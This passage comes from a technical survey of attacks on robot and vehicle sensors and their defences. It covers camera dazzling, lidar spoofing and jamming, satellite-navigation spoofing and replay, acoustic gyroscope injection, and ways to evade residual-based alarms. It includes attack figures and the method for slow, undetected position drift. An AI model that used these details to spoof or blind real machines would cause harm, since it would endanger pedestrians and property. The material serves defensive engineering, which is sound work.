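The percentages are easy to misread because the comparison lights brightened the scene. On the Wyze camera, the median brightness was 68.2 under steady light, 9.0 under FLASH and 11.2 with no added light. The typical FLASH picture was therefore only about 20 percent darker than one of the same dim room without an attack. The timing of the light clearly matters, since a bright light normally makes a picture brighter, but the typical picture was not black.

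More than a quarter of the frames from the camera without HDR were at least 50 percent darker than under the comparison lights, so HDR's merging of exposures does not explain the whole effect.

The Wyze camera switched on its spotlight or infrared lamp, as it normally does in the dark, in all ten FLASH trials and in none of the ten trials with each comparison light. An attacker could therefore trigger an automatic response as well as spoil the picture.

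The eighth platform was the comma 3X, a device that runs the driver-assistance software OpenPilot. Domeke and colleagues fitted it in a parked car and placed the light 3 metres directly in front. In 23 percent of frames, the area around a traffic cone was at least 50 percent darker than without the attack, and the cone's contrast with its background fell by as much as 90.8 percent. But a speed limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter, with glare around them. OpenPilot normally showed a green path when the road was clear and a red one when it was blocked, but it showed neither under FLASH.

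This test, done at night and short range with a stationary camera, does not establish that a moving car would hit the cone. OpenPilot was not driving, and Domeke and colleagues did not observe its internal decisions. In their simulation, the effect fell sharply beyond about 10 metres and stayed below 8 percent in daylight. A car at 50 kilometres per hour crosses those 10 metres in 0.7 seconds, and its angle to the light keeps changing, so an attacker might not be able to sustain the effect.

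These limits are less reassuring for unattended machines. A thief can choose a dark street and wait until a delivery robot stops at a crossing, and a sensing station never moves.

### How false light changes a lidar's measurements

Lidar supplies its own light. If the echo of a laser pulse returns after a time *t*, the distance is

*d* = *ct* / 2,

where *c* is the speed of light. The division by two allows for the journey there and back. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a return delayed by 67 nanoseconds has apparently travelled 20 metres more, and the object appears 10 metres farther away. Repeating this in thousands of directions gives a point cloud, a three-dimensional map of the surroundings.

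An attacker can send pulses into a lidar's receiver at the wavelength the lidar uses. *ATLAS* (2026), a set of simulated attacks for testing lidar software, distinguishes between injecting points to create a false object, which can make a vehicle brake, and removing points to hide a real one. To hide a pedestrian, for example, the attacker can flood the receiver with pulses stronger than the real echoes. A lidar usually keeps only the strongest peak in each direction, so it records randomly scattered points in place of the pedestrian.

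Flooding a sensor with light is called blinding, although lidar researchers often call it jamming. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) reports that it is typically detectable, because the density of lidar points changes abruptly, and that it ends when the interference stops.

Mirrors can fool a lidar without any electronics. A pulse that bounces off a mirror to a wall and back takes longer to return, so the wall appears behind the mirror. Checking whether the pulse is genuine would not help, because the returning light is the lidar's own. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) tested mirrors against spinning lidars, but only at low speed and in clear, dry weather.

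### Random timing, pulse pairs and tests at driving speed

An attacker who wants to place false points precisely has to know when the lidar will fire. Newer lidars vary this time at random, originally to avoid interfering with one another. If the pulse leaves 300 nanoseconds earlier or later than the attacker expected, the false point is 45 metres out of place. Some lidars instead use pulse fingerprinting, sending two pulses for each measurement and accepting only echoes with the right interval between them.

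Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, studied nine lidars. These are some of their results for injected points:

| Lidar | Protection | Largest error from random timing | Injected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | None | – | 6,523, in a chosen shape |
| Helios | Random timing | 5.3 m | 3,203 |
| Livox Horizon | Random timing | 45.0 m | 19,182 |
| OS1-32 | Random timing | 57.7 m | 28 |
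| Hesai XT32 | Pulse pairs | – | 113 |

A nearby car produces about 2,000 points, so the attackers could draw a convincing fake car on the old Velodyne. Random timing made it practically impossible to draw a chosen shape, but it did not keep false light out. The Horizon received almost three times as many false points as the Velodyne, all scattered, and the shape of the room was no longer visible in its output. The OS1-32 did much better with a similar amount of randomness, possibly in part because it uses an unusual wavelength.

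Until recently, researchers had tried these attacks only at walking pace or in the laboratory. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on a car travelling at up to 60 kilometres per hour on a private road. Using a device that tracked the car from 110 metres away, the researchers tried to hide a pedestrian standing near the lane. They tested two lidars, the Horizon, which has random timing, and Hesai's AT128, which has pulse fingerprinting. The table shows how often the detection software missed the pedestrian; the attack figures are for 60 kilometres per hour.

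| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, no attack | Horizon, attack | AT128, no attack | AT128, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |

A car at this speed needs about 20 metres to brake, not counting reaction time, so the attack on the Horizon hid the pedestrian almost until it was too late to stop. For the AT128, the figures below 30 metres are hard to interpret because the software missed the pedestrian about half the time even without an attack, but beyond that distance the attack clearly defeated the fingerprinting.

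In a further test, the open-source driving software Autoware controlled the vehicle. In one run it drove into an inflatable car that the attack had hidden, and in another it stopped in front of a false wall and stayed there while the attack lasted. The speeds were 5 and 15 kilometres per hour, and the vehicle had an older lidar with predictable timing. These speeds are slow for a robotaxi, but 15 kilometres per hour is the top speed of the Seoul delivery robots. A thief could also use a false wall to make a robot wait in a particular spot.

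False points can also cause errors in a vehicle's position estimate if the vehicle navigates by comparing the point cloud with a map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) produced errors of at least 4.2 metres in three common positioning programs, more than the width of a typical lane.

### Protecting the camera from the outside in

Each layer of protection deals with some kinds of light and has its own cost:

| Layer | What it helps against | What it costs |
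|---|---|---|
| Hood | Light from outside the camera's view | Space; it also collects dirt and snow |
| Second camera mounted elsewhere | A narrow beam aimed at one lens | Another camera to buy, align and clean |
| Infrared filter | Invisible light | Night vision by infrared lamp |
| Colour filter | A laser of one known colour | The same colour in signs and signals |
| Mechanical shutter | Damage from a lasting beam | All vision while it is closed |
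| Optical limiter | Damage from intense light | Some picture quality; often no help against dazzle |
| Single-shot HDR | Pulses that reach only some exposures | A new sensor with more complicated pixels |
| Exposure check | One corrupted exposure | Delay, and detail from the rejected exposure |
| Image restoration | Flare, blur and small gaps | Computing power and possible invention |

A hood blocks less stray light on a camera with a wider view. A camera that sees 60 degrees to each side needs a hood that flares outwards by 17 millimetres for every 10 millimetres of depth to stay out of the picture. No hood can block light from a source inside the view, which is where an attacker standing in front of the robot will be.

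Filters reduce light by a fixed factor. If a filter passes a thousandth of the light of a laser's colour, a beam 500 times too bright for the sensor becomes harmless, but one a million times too bright is still 1,000 times too bright. An attacker can also switch to a laser of another colour. An infrared filter is a better choice for a camera that works by street lighting, because it blocks no light that the driving software needs. Kühr and colleagues propose it as a defence, along with software that checks for the unnatural tint that infrared light leaves. A camera that relies on infrared lamps to see at night can't use this filter.

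A mechanical shutter takes milliseconds to close, but a pulsed laser can damage a sensor in nanoseconds. An optical limiter, a material that darkens under intense light, can react much faster. However, many limiters respond only to light far brighter than the level that saturates the sensor, so they protect it from damage but don't stop it from being dazzled. Peng and colleagues found no existing optical technique that combined sufficient speed, colour range, stability and picture quality.

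Single-shot HDR captures bright and dark parts of a scene at once, for instance with a large and a small light-sensitive area in each pixel. Domeke and colleagues do not expect FLASH to work on these sensors, because there is no sequence of exposures to disturb. Steady glare can still hide an object. In the earlier example, a small light-sensitive area with a hundredth of the sensitivity would collect 220 electrons from the pavement and 222 from the object, a difference well below the noise of about 15.

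If a robot already has an ordinary HDR camera, its software can check the exposures before merging them. Domeke and colleagues' program compares the brightness of each exposure with recent normal values, discards one that differs too much and merges the rest. It found the corrupted exposure in all 756 cases and rejected no clean ones. The median brightness error in the final picture fell from 60.5 to 12.6 percent.

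This was an easy test because the scenes were simulated and all at night, each picture had three exposures, and the attack always corrupted the long one. A real pulse may fall in two exposures, and an ambulance's flashing lights could make the program discard a good one. At night the long exposure also holds most of the shadow detail, so discarding it makes the picture poorer. The prototype took 109 milliseconds per picture, during which a robot at 15 kilometres per hour moves 45 centimetres. Optimised code would probably be faster, but the check has to run inside the camera's processing, which most makers keep closed to customers.

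Domeke and colleagues also suggest shifting the capture times slightly at random, much as lidars do, or lighting the scene with a lamp. They did not test either idea. The lamp seems promising because even weak room lighting greatly reduced the effect of FLASH on the iPhone, but a lamp uses battery power and may annoy people in the street.

Image restoration works best when the optics are designed for it. Peng and colleagues designed a thin, patterned plate for the front of the lens that spreads a laser spot across the sensor, and an AI model that removes the resulting blur. If a spot with a million times the light needed to saturate one pixel were spread evenly over 4 million pixels, each would reach only a quarter of saturation. The plate can't spread the laser this evenly because it must also let the ordinary scene through with as little blur as possible.

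The model was trained on 100,000 images with simulated lasers of different colours and strengths. Restored picture quality was 10.1 percent better than with other plates designed by machine learning. Quality here means resemblance to the original picture, so a restored street scene can score well even if it is missing a bollard the robot needs to avoid. The model also fills in saturated areas with realistic-looking content. A robot should therefore record which pixels the model has filled in and treat them as unseen, even if they appear to show clear pavement.

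### Recovering the echoes behind a lidar attack

A lidar can do better than a saturated camera because the real echo often reaches its receiver. The receiver records a full waveform, the strength of the returning light over time, but most lidars keep only the highest peak and discard the rest, often including the real echo.

In *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation*, Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026) used the discarded full-waveform data. Many lidars measure in several directions at once. An attacker's beam is wider than the lidar, so it produces the same pattern in all the receivers, while real echoes arrive at different times from objects at different distances. An AI model can use this difference to mark and remove the attack pulses.

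In simulated attacks, the model recovered more than 82 percent of the points. Simply subtracting the average of the receivers recovered less than half, because remnants of the attack pulses still looked like objects. In real attacks on a lidar built with a major supplier, the detection software found almost nothing without the model. The model recovered 92 percent of the hidden vehicles when the lidar was stationary and 73 percent when it was moving at up to 30.5 kilometres per hour.

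More than a quarter of the vehicles stayed hidden in the moving tests, and people may be harder to recover because they return fewer points. Owners can't add the method to most existing lidars, which don't output the waveform. The method processed about 32 scans per second, which is fast enough for driving, but it ran on a high-end graphics card that would be expensive for a delivery robot and use a lot of power. The robot could save power by running the model only when a simpler detector flags a possible attack.

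Another approach is to make the fingerprint harder to match. Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, built a lidar chip designed to send pairs of pulses in which both the interval and the ratio of the two strengths change at random. It accepts an echo only if

|Δ*t*(measured) − Δ*t*(sent)| ≤ *τ* and |*r*(measured) − *r*(sent)| ≤ *ε*.

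Here Δ*t* is the interval, *r* is the ratio, and *τ* and *ε* are the permitted errors. A dark or distant object weakens both pulses by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same.

Suppose a flood of pulses contains 50 pairs, each with a 5 percent chance of matching the interval. The chance that at least one gets through is 92 percent. If each pair also has to match the ratio, again with a 5 percent chance, the chance that at least one gets through falls to 12 percent.

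In the experiment, the lidar under attack correctly measured a pedestrian 40 metres away in 73 percent of attempts with the new fingerprint and in none without it. The team scanned the scene twice indoors, with the laser at different strengths, and applied the check to the recordings afterwards, as the chip did not yet check the echoes itself. An attacker who relays the lidar's own pulses would also send back the right interval and ratio, so this attack needs a separate defence.

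Eye safety limits how elaborate a fingerprint can be. Doubling the number of pulses at the same strength doubles the laser light emitted into the street. If designers halve the strength of each pulse to compensate, the range falls by about 30 percent, because an echo from a large surface weakens with the square of the distance. Frequency-modulated lidar avoids some of the problem by comparing the returning light with its own laser beam, which makes it less sensitive to light from other sources. However, Nonaka and colleagues consider it still too expensive for many vehicles.

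### Detecting the camera's own blindness

If something gets through these layers, the robot should at least detect that it can't see. Simple signs are a large share of saturated pixels, a sudden loss of contrast, or a picture that stays the same while the robot is moving, as it would with tape over the lens. Low sun can produce some of the same signs. The cause doesn't matter for the robot's immediate safety, since it can't see the kerb either way, but the owner will want to know it to decide whether to send someone.

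Tsai and colleagues tested a learned detector on a small model car. They shone a laser into the car's depth camera, which measures distances, and recorded how the car behaved with the laser on and off. The best of seven methods classified 83.8 percent of 88,976 samples correctly and detected 89.4 percent of those recorded under attack. About a fifth of its alarms were false. Since half the samples were normal, it raised an alarm for roughly 22 percent of normal samples.

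In a separate test of the alarm threshold, the detector missed none of 13,902 attack samples and raised a false alarm for 155 of 3,893 normal ones, or 4 percent. With a wider margin, false alarms rose to 7.5 percent. The difference between 22 and 4 percent suggests that the result depends heavily on the data chosen for the test. Even at 4 percent, a robot that checked ten times a second would raise a false alarm every 2.5 seconds on average.

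The robot can be set to react only when at least eight of ten checks within a second raise an alarm. With this rule, the detector with the 22 percent false alarm rate would cause a false reaction about once every two hours and still recognise 92 percent of attacks within the first second. These figures assume that errors are independent, but glare from a low sun or a wet road lasts much longer than a second, so false alarms would tend to cluster and meet the threshold. Before letting the detector stop the robot, the owner has to test it on the robot's actual routes at the times of day when the sun is low.

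## Guarding position, motion and distance sensors against false signals

A delivery robot also needs sensors for things a camera measures poorly. A satellite receiver gives its position, gyroscopes and accelerometers measure how it turns and speeds up, and radar or ultrasonic sensors measure the distance to obstacles. All of them respond to radio waves or sound from any source, including an attacker.

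### Why satellite signals are easy to imitate

A satellite receiver measures how long a radio signal takes to arrive from each satellite and multiplies this time by the speed of light. The result for satellite *i* is

*ρ*ᵢ = |**s**ᵢ − **x**| + *cb*,

where **s**ᵢ is the satellite's position, **x** the robot's position, *c* the speed of light and *b* the error of the robot's clock. Three coordinates and the clock error make four unknowns, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. An error of 33 nanoseconds in one arrival time changes that distance by 10 metres.

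Satellite navigation signals come from about 20,000 kilometres away and are weaker than the receiver's own noise by the time they reach it. The receiver can find them only because it has the code that each satellite repeats. The civilian codes are public so that anyone can build a receiver, but this also lets anyone build a transmitter that imitates a satellite. A transmitter 100 metres away needs about 40 billion times less power than a satellite to produce an equally strong signal at the receiver.

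A jammer drowns out the satellite signals. A crude spoofer makes the reported position jump, and software can reject a jump of 500 metres in a second because no delivery robot moves that fast. Lecture slides from the KAIST System Security Lab in South Korea distinguish this "hard" spoofing from "soft" spoofing, or seamless takeover. In a soft attack, the false signals first match the timing of the real ones but are slightly stronger, so the receiver locks on to them without a jump. The attacker then gradually shifts their timing.

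If the error in the reported position grows by half a metre per second, it reaches 30 metres after a minute, even though no single reading looks wrong. When the reported position drifts to the left, the robot steers right to return to its route and leaves the pavement. To match the timing, the attacker has to know the antenna's position and motion quite precisely. This is easier with a parked robot or a sensing station than with a drone in gusty wind.

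A spoofing transmitter may be nearby or far away. *SAVIOR* (Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues, 2020) mentions spoofing that affected more than 24 ships in the Black Sea, probably as a side effect of defences against drones. The effects can outlast the signal. Aviation Week's *Spoofing* quotes the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, as saying that aircraft spoofed before reaching the North Atlantic could not recover in flight. An unattended machine should therefore be able to restart its receiver and discard stored time and satellite data without help.

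### Galileo's signed navigation data

Europe's Galileo satellites now let receivers check where navigation data came from. The service, Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), has been operational since 24 July 2025. It works in three steps:

1. A satellite sends its navigation data with a short check value, which Galileo calculates with a key that it has not yet released.
2. About 30 seconds later, the satellite sends the key, and the receiver recalculates the check value.
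3. The receiver hashes the key repeatedly until it reaches an older key that it has already verified. Galileo made the keys in reverse order, so each is the hash of the next, and nobody can work out the next key from the old ones. A digital signature protects the first key in the chain.

As with signed updates, the receiver holds only a public key, but its clock must be accurate to within about 30 seconds. If the clock is 40 seconds slow, an attacker can sign false data with a key that Galileo has just released, and the receiver will treat the data as if it had been sent before the key's release. The signature on the first key uses ECDSA, so Galileo will also have to move to post-quantum cryptography.

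Since December 2025, all newly registered trucks and buses in the EU have needed a tachograph that supports OSNMA, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). One company has built OSNMA into a chip for small devices such as asset trackers. OSNMA authenticates only Galileo's data so far, with GPS data to follow.

The Service Centre states that OSNMA does not prevent spoofing or protect against jamming. OSNMA authenticates the data a satellite sends, but the robot's position also depends on when the signal arrives. An attacker can record genuine signals on a roof and replay them in the street. The signatures remain valid, and the replay delays all the signals equally, which changes only *b* in the equation. The robot therefore calculates the position of the attacker's antenna on the roof. EUSPA's *Galileo to be the first GNSS to offer authentication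 service worldwide* says that OSNMA makes spoofing significantly harder, partly because the signal becomes unpredictable. This unpredictability hinders an attacker who generates false signals, but not one who replays a recording, because the recording already contains the unpredictable parts.

A second service, described in the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*, will authenticate the ranging signal itself. The satellites encrypt the code on one of their signals, and receivers download files containing pieces of that code, which are themselves encrypted with future OSNMA keys. A receiver records the signal, waits for the key, decrypts the matching piece and checks whether the recording contains it. An attacker can't generate the code in advance but could still relay the real signal with a small delay.

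Galileo began testing the service in December 2025 and had not declared it operational by July 2026. It is designed to authenticate a measurement every 30 seconds. A delivery robot at full speed covers 125 metres in that time. A sensing station without a connection would have to store the files beforehand.

### Checking direction, power and clock

Real satellites are spread across the sky, while a simple spoofer sends every false signal from one place. Two antennas can reveal the difference. If they are half a wavelength apart (about 9.5 centimetres), a signal reaches one of them later than the other by

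180° × cos *θ*

of its wave cycle, where *θ* is the angle between the signal's direction and the line joining the antennas. Satellites at 30, 60 and 90 degrees give differences of 156, 90 and 0 degrees. A single transmitter gives the same difference for all of them. Reflections from buildings blur the measurement, so the receiver should compare several satellites over a few seconds. With more antennas, it can also suppress signals from a jammer's direction.

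A power check flags any satellite signal stronger than it would be under an open sky, since trees and walls only weaken signals. A careful spoofer can evade this check by keeping its signal below that level.

A clock check tests for sudden changes in the clock offset *b*. If a replay delays the signals by 1 microsecond, the robot's clock appears to jump by that amount, which a receiver in continuous use can detect. An attacker can hide the jump by jamming the receiver first. If the clock's drift is uncertain by 0.1 parts per million, ten minutes of jamming leave an uncertainty of 60 microseconds, enough to hide the replay.

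| False signal | Signed data | Direction | Power | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented data, switched on abruptly | Detects | Detects | Usually detects | Usually detects |
| Real data with gradually shifted timing | Usually misses | Detects | May miss | May miss |
| Genuine signals replayed from one antenna | Misses | Detects | May miss | Detects if the delay exceeds the clock's uncertainty |
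| Genuine signals replayed from several places | Misses | May miss | May miss | As above |

For a robot with room for two antennas, the direction check is the best addition to OSNMA because it catches replayed signals that pass the signature check. The robot can also compare its position with data from its wheel and motion sensors.

### How common the interference is

The best figures come from airlines. Jamming events rose by 67 percent and spoofing events by 193 percent between 2023 and 2025, according to data from the airline association IATA summarised in Aviación al Día's *2025 IATA Annual Safety Report* (2026). Losses of GPS reception rose from 31 per 1,000 flights in 2022 to 59 in 2025, according to IATA figures reported by Telangana Today (2026).

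Incident counts vary widely by source. The RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026) cites about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025 from the EU's aviation safety agency, along with an estimate that the true number is 50 times higher. According to a presentation published by ICAO (2026), pilots reported only 2.6 to 8.1 percent of the interference that monitoring detected between December 2025 and May 2026, which implies a true number 12 to 38 times the reported one. An unattended machine has no pilot to report interference, so its receiver should log every loss of signal and failed check.

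Satellite navigation interference varies greatly by location. *Interference in European Skies* (2025), from Radionavlab, describes a report by six European countries that counted almost 123,000 affected flights, with much of the interference in Russian airspace. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference* (2026) also lists affected regions in the North Atlantic, South America and Asia.

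These rates don't apply to street robots, which are within range of far fewer transmitters. The distance to the horizon from a height *h* is about √(2*Rh*), where *R* is the Earth's radius. An aircraft at an altitude of 10 kilometres can therefore receive signals from a ground transmitter about 360 kilometres away. That range falls to about 36 kilometres for a survey drone at 100 metres and to less than 4 kilometres for a robot with its antenna at 1 metre, even with no buildings in the way. A drone operator should check the regional figures before a flight, but for a delivery robot, a thief with a small jammer is probably the more relevant threat.

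### How sound creates false motion

Gyroscopes in drones and robots contain a tiny mass that vibrates back and forth. When the machine turns, the Coriolis force pushes the mass sideways with a strength of

*F* = 2*mωv*,

where *m* is the mass, *v* its speed and *ω* the rate of turn. The chip measures the sideways movement and calculates *ω*. Sound at the structure's resonant frequency, at which it vibrates most easily, also moves the mass sideways, and the chip reports a turn that isn't happening. Accelerometers have a mass on a spring and a similar weakness.

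In *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* (2015), Son, Shin and colleagues played sound from a consumer speaker at 15 types of gyroscope and found that seven resonated. They then attached a small speaker to each of two drones, 10 centimetres above the gyroscope. One drone lost control and crashed in all 20 trials. The other kept flying because the sound affected only the gyroscope's reading of its heading, which its compass also measured.

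The often-quoted range of 37.58 metres from this work is a calculation that assumes a source producing 140 decibels at 1 metre and perfect aim at a flying drone. The other eight gyroscopes are not necessarily safe, because the data sheets for five of them list resonant frequencies that the test did not find.

These attacks disrupted the sensor without controlling it. A steady tone at resonance makes the output swing between positive and negative values, as *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) explains. Whether an attacker can control the output depends on how the electronics sample the signal. If they take 250 readings a second, a tone of 5,040 hertz looks like a slow oscillation of 40 hertz, because 5,040 = 20 × 250 + 40. A tone of exactly 5,000 hertz would look like a constant turn, but a tiny drift in the sampling rate would make the output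 oscillate again.

In *Injected and Delivered*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2018) worked around this drift by adjusting the sound as they went. They tested 25 devices, including scooters, small robots and phones. Sound affected 23 of them, and the team could steer the output of 17. They saw effects from up to 7.8 metres away, but controlling a device generally required a half to a third of its maximum distance. In one test, an app used a phone's own speaker to rotate the heading in its navigation display by more than 360 degrees in 32 seconds. A robot that talks to pedestrians also has a loudspeaker that could be used this way, so its designers should mount the loudspeaker away from the gyroscope and limit it to speech frequencies.

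In the latest result, published in *Banshee*, Li, Brewington and colleagues (2026) used sound to turn a drone's camera through its gimbal, the motorised mount that keeps it steady, so that a drone following one person switched to another. This worked in 60 percent of flight trials against a commercial drone's own tracking software, and the drone lost its target in a further 20 percent. The sound came from a device fixed to the gimbal housing. In bench tests without contact, the speaker was about 10 centimetres away. Li and colleagues think specialised emitters might reach beyond 100 metres, but did not test this.

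### Damping, filtering and sampling

Damping is the most dependable remedy because it weakens the sound before it reaches the sensor. Tu and colleagues cite tests in which 12 millimetres of fine metal-fibre cloth cut the false signal by 65 to 90 percent. Sound pressure in open air halves when the distance doubles, so an attacker would have to move in to between about a third and a tenth of the original distance for the same effect. At 90 percent, a range of 7.8 metres shrinks to 78 centimetres. The padding takes up space and traps heat, and it can't help much against a device attached to the machine.

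A digital filter can fail to separate a drone's slow turns from the fast vibration caused by sound, because sampling turns that vibration into a slow signal before it reaches the filter. Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Un-Rocking Drones*, found a further problem in sampling jitter, the small irregularities in the time between readings. In a simulation with perfect timing, the false signal stayed at 100 hertz, and a filter that blocks everything above 30 hertz removed it. With realistic timing, the signal spread across 0 to 125 hertz, and part of it passed through the filter. Jitter of 80 microseconds was enough to crash the simulated drone during an attack on its gyroscope, and the timing of a real drone varied by 103 microseconds.

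Randomising the sampling times prevents an attacker from creating a steady false turn, but it spreads the noise in the same way as jitter and makes a crash more likely. It may still be worthwhile for a wheeled robot, which won't fall over, but it is a bad choice for a drone.

Jeong and colleagues instead trained an AI model to remove the false signal. In the strongest simulated attacks, it cut the typical gyroscope error from 2.83 radians per second to less than 0.3, well below the 1.41 that crashed the drones. The training data imitated the resonance of one sensor, so a fleet with a different sensor would probably need a retrained model.

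### Interference in the wiring

Electromagnetic injection bypasses the sensor. Any wire picks up radio waves to some extent, and *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* describes attacks on circuits that unintentionally act as antennas. Son and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers sent false waveforms into the wire between a heart implant's sensor and the converter that turns its voltage into numbers. The false signals made the implant withhold pacing or could have led it to deliver unnecessary shocks. Digital connections are also vulnerable. The KAIST System Security Lab lists a 2023 attack on the channel between a drone's motion sensors and its control unit.

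There is no single safe distance, because the range depends on the transmitter, the wiring and the case. Three defences protect different parts of the path:

| Defence | What it protects | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Shielding | Everything inside the metal | Gaps, and cables that carry interference in |
| Differential wiring | The signal between two points | Interference that affects the two wires unequally |
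| Authenticated sensor data | Digital messages after the sensor has made them | False voltages before that point, and lost messages |

A shield that reduces the induced voltage by a factor of 100 forces the attacker to use 10,000 times as much power from the same place.

Differential wiring sends a signal as the difference between two wires. If one carries +5 millivolts and the other −5, the receiver measures 10. Interference that adds 50 millivolts to both gives 55 and 45, and the difference is still 10. If one wire picks up 2 percent more interference than the other, the error is 1 millivolt, a tenth of the signal. Twisting the wires together keeps the interference on each nearly equal.

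If the sensor authenticates its messages, the controller can reject any that interference has altered, but it still won't have the correct reading. A drone that loses all its motion data will crash, as it would with false data. Authentication also can't detect interference that enters before the analog-to-digital converter, because the sensor will authenticate the wrong number. Shielding should therefore come first, along with short wires and a converter as close to the sensor as possible.

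### Echoes that have to carry a code

Radar measures distance by timing radio echoes, and ultrasonic sensors do the same with sound. An attacker can send a false echo or drown out the real one. *Light Commands* (2020) cites work that did both to cars' ultrasonic sensors.

As with lidar, a radar can make its echoes harder to fake by changing its transmission at random and accepting only echoes that match. Suppose a radar sends a new 64-bit code each time and tolerates 8 wrong bits, because noise corrupts real echoes too. A false echo with random bits passes about once in 3.6 billion attempts, or once in nearly six years at 20 measurements a second. If the designers tolerate 16 wrong bits to get a longer range, a false echo passes every 22 minutes on average. The radar should then require several matching echoes in a row before it brakes.

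An attacker who listens to each transmission and sends it straight back has the right code but can't answer before hearing the signal, so the false obstacle appears no closer than the attacker's device. The exception is an attacker who starts to answer before a pulse has ended, which can make the obstacle appear at most 30 centimetres closer with 2-nanosecond pulses. Pulses of 1 microsecond would allow 150 metres.

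Ultra-wideband (UWB) radio uses such short pulses to measure the distance between two devices, such as a robot and a customer's phone. Both devices derive the same secret pulse sequence from a shared key and use it only once. If the robot opens its lid only for a phone within 2 metres, the signal's round trip takes at most 13 nanoseconds, not counting the phone's known processing time. A thief who relays the signals to a customer 100 metres away adds 667 nanoseconds, so the lid stays shut because of this timing check, which the car keys in the relay attacks lacked.

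Ultrasonic sensors can't use long codes because each bit takes too long to send. At half a millisecond per bit, a 64-bit code lasts 32 milliseconds, and a sensor that can't listen while transmitting misses everything within 5.5 metres. A 4-bit code reduces this to 34 centimetres, but an attacker can guess it once in 16 attempts on average. Ultrasonic sensors are therefore better as a backup for slow manoeuvres than as the only evidence that the way is clear.

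No code helps if the attacker floods the receiver. In that case the sensor should report that it has no valid measurement, because if it reports no echo, the driving software may treat the path as clear.

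## Cross-checking sensors and working without the ones that fail

Damping, filters and pulse codes each protect one sensor, and each lets some attacks through. A delivery robot can catch many of these by comparing its sensors with one another. For example, a false lidar obstacle has to match the camera's picture to go unnoticed. The designer has to decide how much disagreement is suspicious and how the robot should work out which sensor is wrong.

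### Turning disagreement into an alarm

A residual is the difference between what a sensor reports and what a model or another sensor predicts. Suppose the robot's satellite receiver reports a position once a second. The robot predicts each position by taking the previous one and adding the movement its wheels and gyroscope have measured since. If the prediction is 104.2 metres along the street and the receiver reports 104.5, the residual is 0.3 metres.

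Residuals are rarely zero, because wheels slip and receivers are noisy. The simplest test raises an alarm when a single residual exceeds a limit. That limit has to tolerate the worst ordinary reading, so a lasting error just below it goes unnoticed. The cumulative-sum test adds up small excesses instead:

*S*(*k*) = max(0, *S*(*k*−1) + |*r*(*k*)| − *b*)

Here *r*(*k*) is the residual at check *k*, and *b* is an allowance for ordinary error. The sum *S* grows while the residuals are larger than *b* and shrinks while they are smaller, but it can't fall below zero. The robot raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a threshold *τ*. In this example *b* is 0.5 metres, *τ* is 2 metres, and an attack starts at the fifth check:

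| Check | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual (m) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Sum *S* (m) | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.3 |

The alarm comes at the eighth check, on the fourth false reading. A limit of 1.5 metres on single residuals would have missed the attack. With a constant residual, the alarm takes about *τ* / (|*r*| − *b*) checks, or 4 for a residual of 1 metre and 20 for 0.6 metres.

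The sum also catches an attacker who falsifies only every other reading. If the residuals alternate between 1.3 metres and zero, *S* grows by 0.3 metres with each pair of readings and passes the threshold at the eleventh check.

### How far a patient attacker can get

An attacker who keeps every residual below *b* never sets off the alarm, because *S* stays at zero. Each prediction in the example starts from the last reported position, so the robot accepts up to 0.5 metres of new error every second. A soft spoofing attack can therefore move the reported position by 30 metres in a minute without an alarm.

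Quinonez and colleagues describe the most damaging attack that this test can't detect. The attacker first uses up the whole threshold with a single jump of *τ* + *b*, then adds *b* at every check. In the example, that is 2.5 metres followed by 0.5 metres a second, or 32 metres after 60 checks. The attacker gains the threshold's 2 metres only once but the allowance's 0.5 metres every second, so over a long attack, reducing *b* protects the robot far more than reducing *τ*. But if *b* is smaller than the ordinary residuals, the sum rises even without an attack, so the designer needs a more accurate model to reduce *b* safely.

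The robot can also make its predictions without the sensor it is checking. For example, it can use dead reckoning, tracking its position from the depot with only its wheels and gyroscope. If this is accurate to 1 percent of the distance travelled, a robot moving at 15 kilometres per hour may be off by 2.5 metres after a minute, and an attacker can hide only an error of about that size. The uncertainty grows to 25 metres after ten minutes, so the robot needs a trustworthy position from time to time, for instance from matching a lidar scan to a map.

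Some machines stay on course only because their controllers constantly correct them. In a hovering drone, for example, small tilts grow unless corrected. Pajic warns in *Securing Autonomy for Contested World* that an attacker who can falsify all the readings the controller uses can push such a machine arbitrarily far off course while the readings remain almost indistinguishable from normal ones. No residual test can prevent this, because every reading it checks is false.

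### How many sensors can be wrong

The machine must next find the false sensor and recover its true state, meaning its position, speed and heading. A system is observable if its sensor readings over time determine that state. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, proved that a machine with up to *q* corrupted sensors can always recover its true state only if it stays observable after losing any 2*q* sensors.

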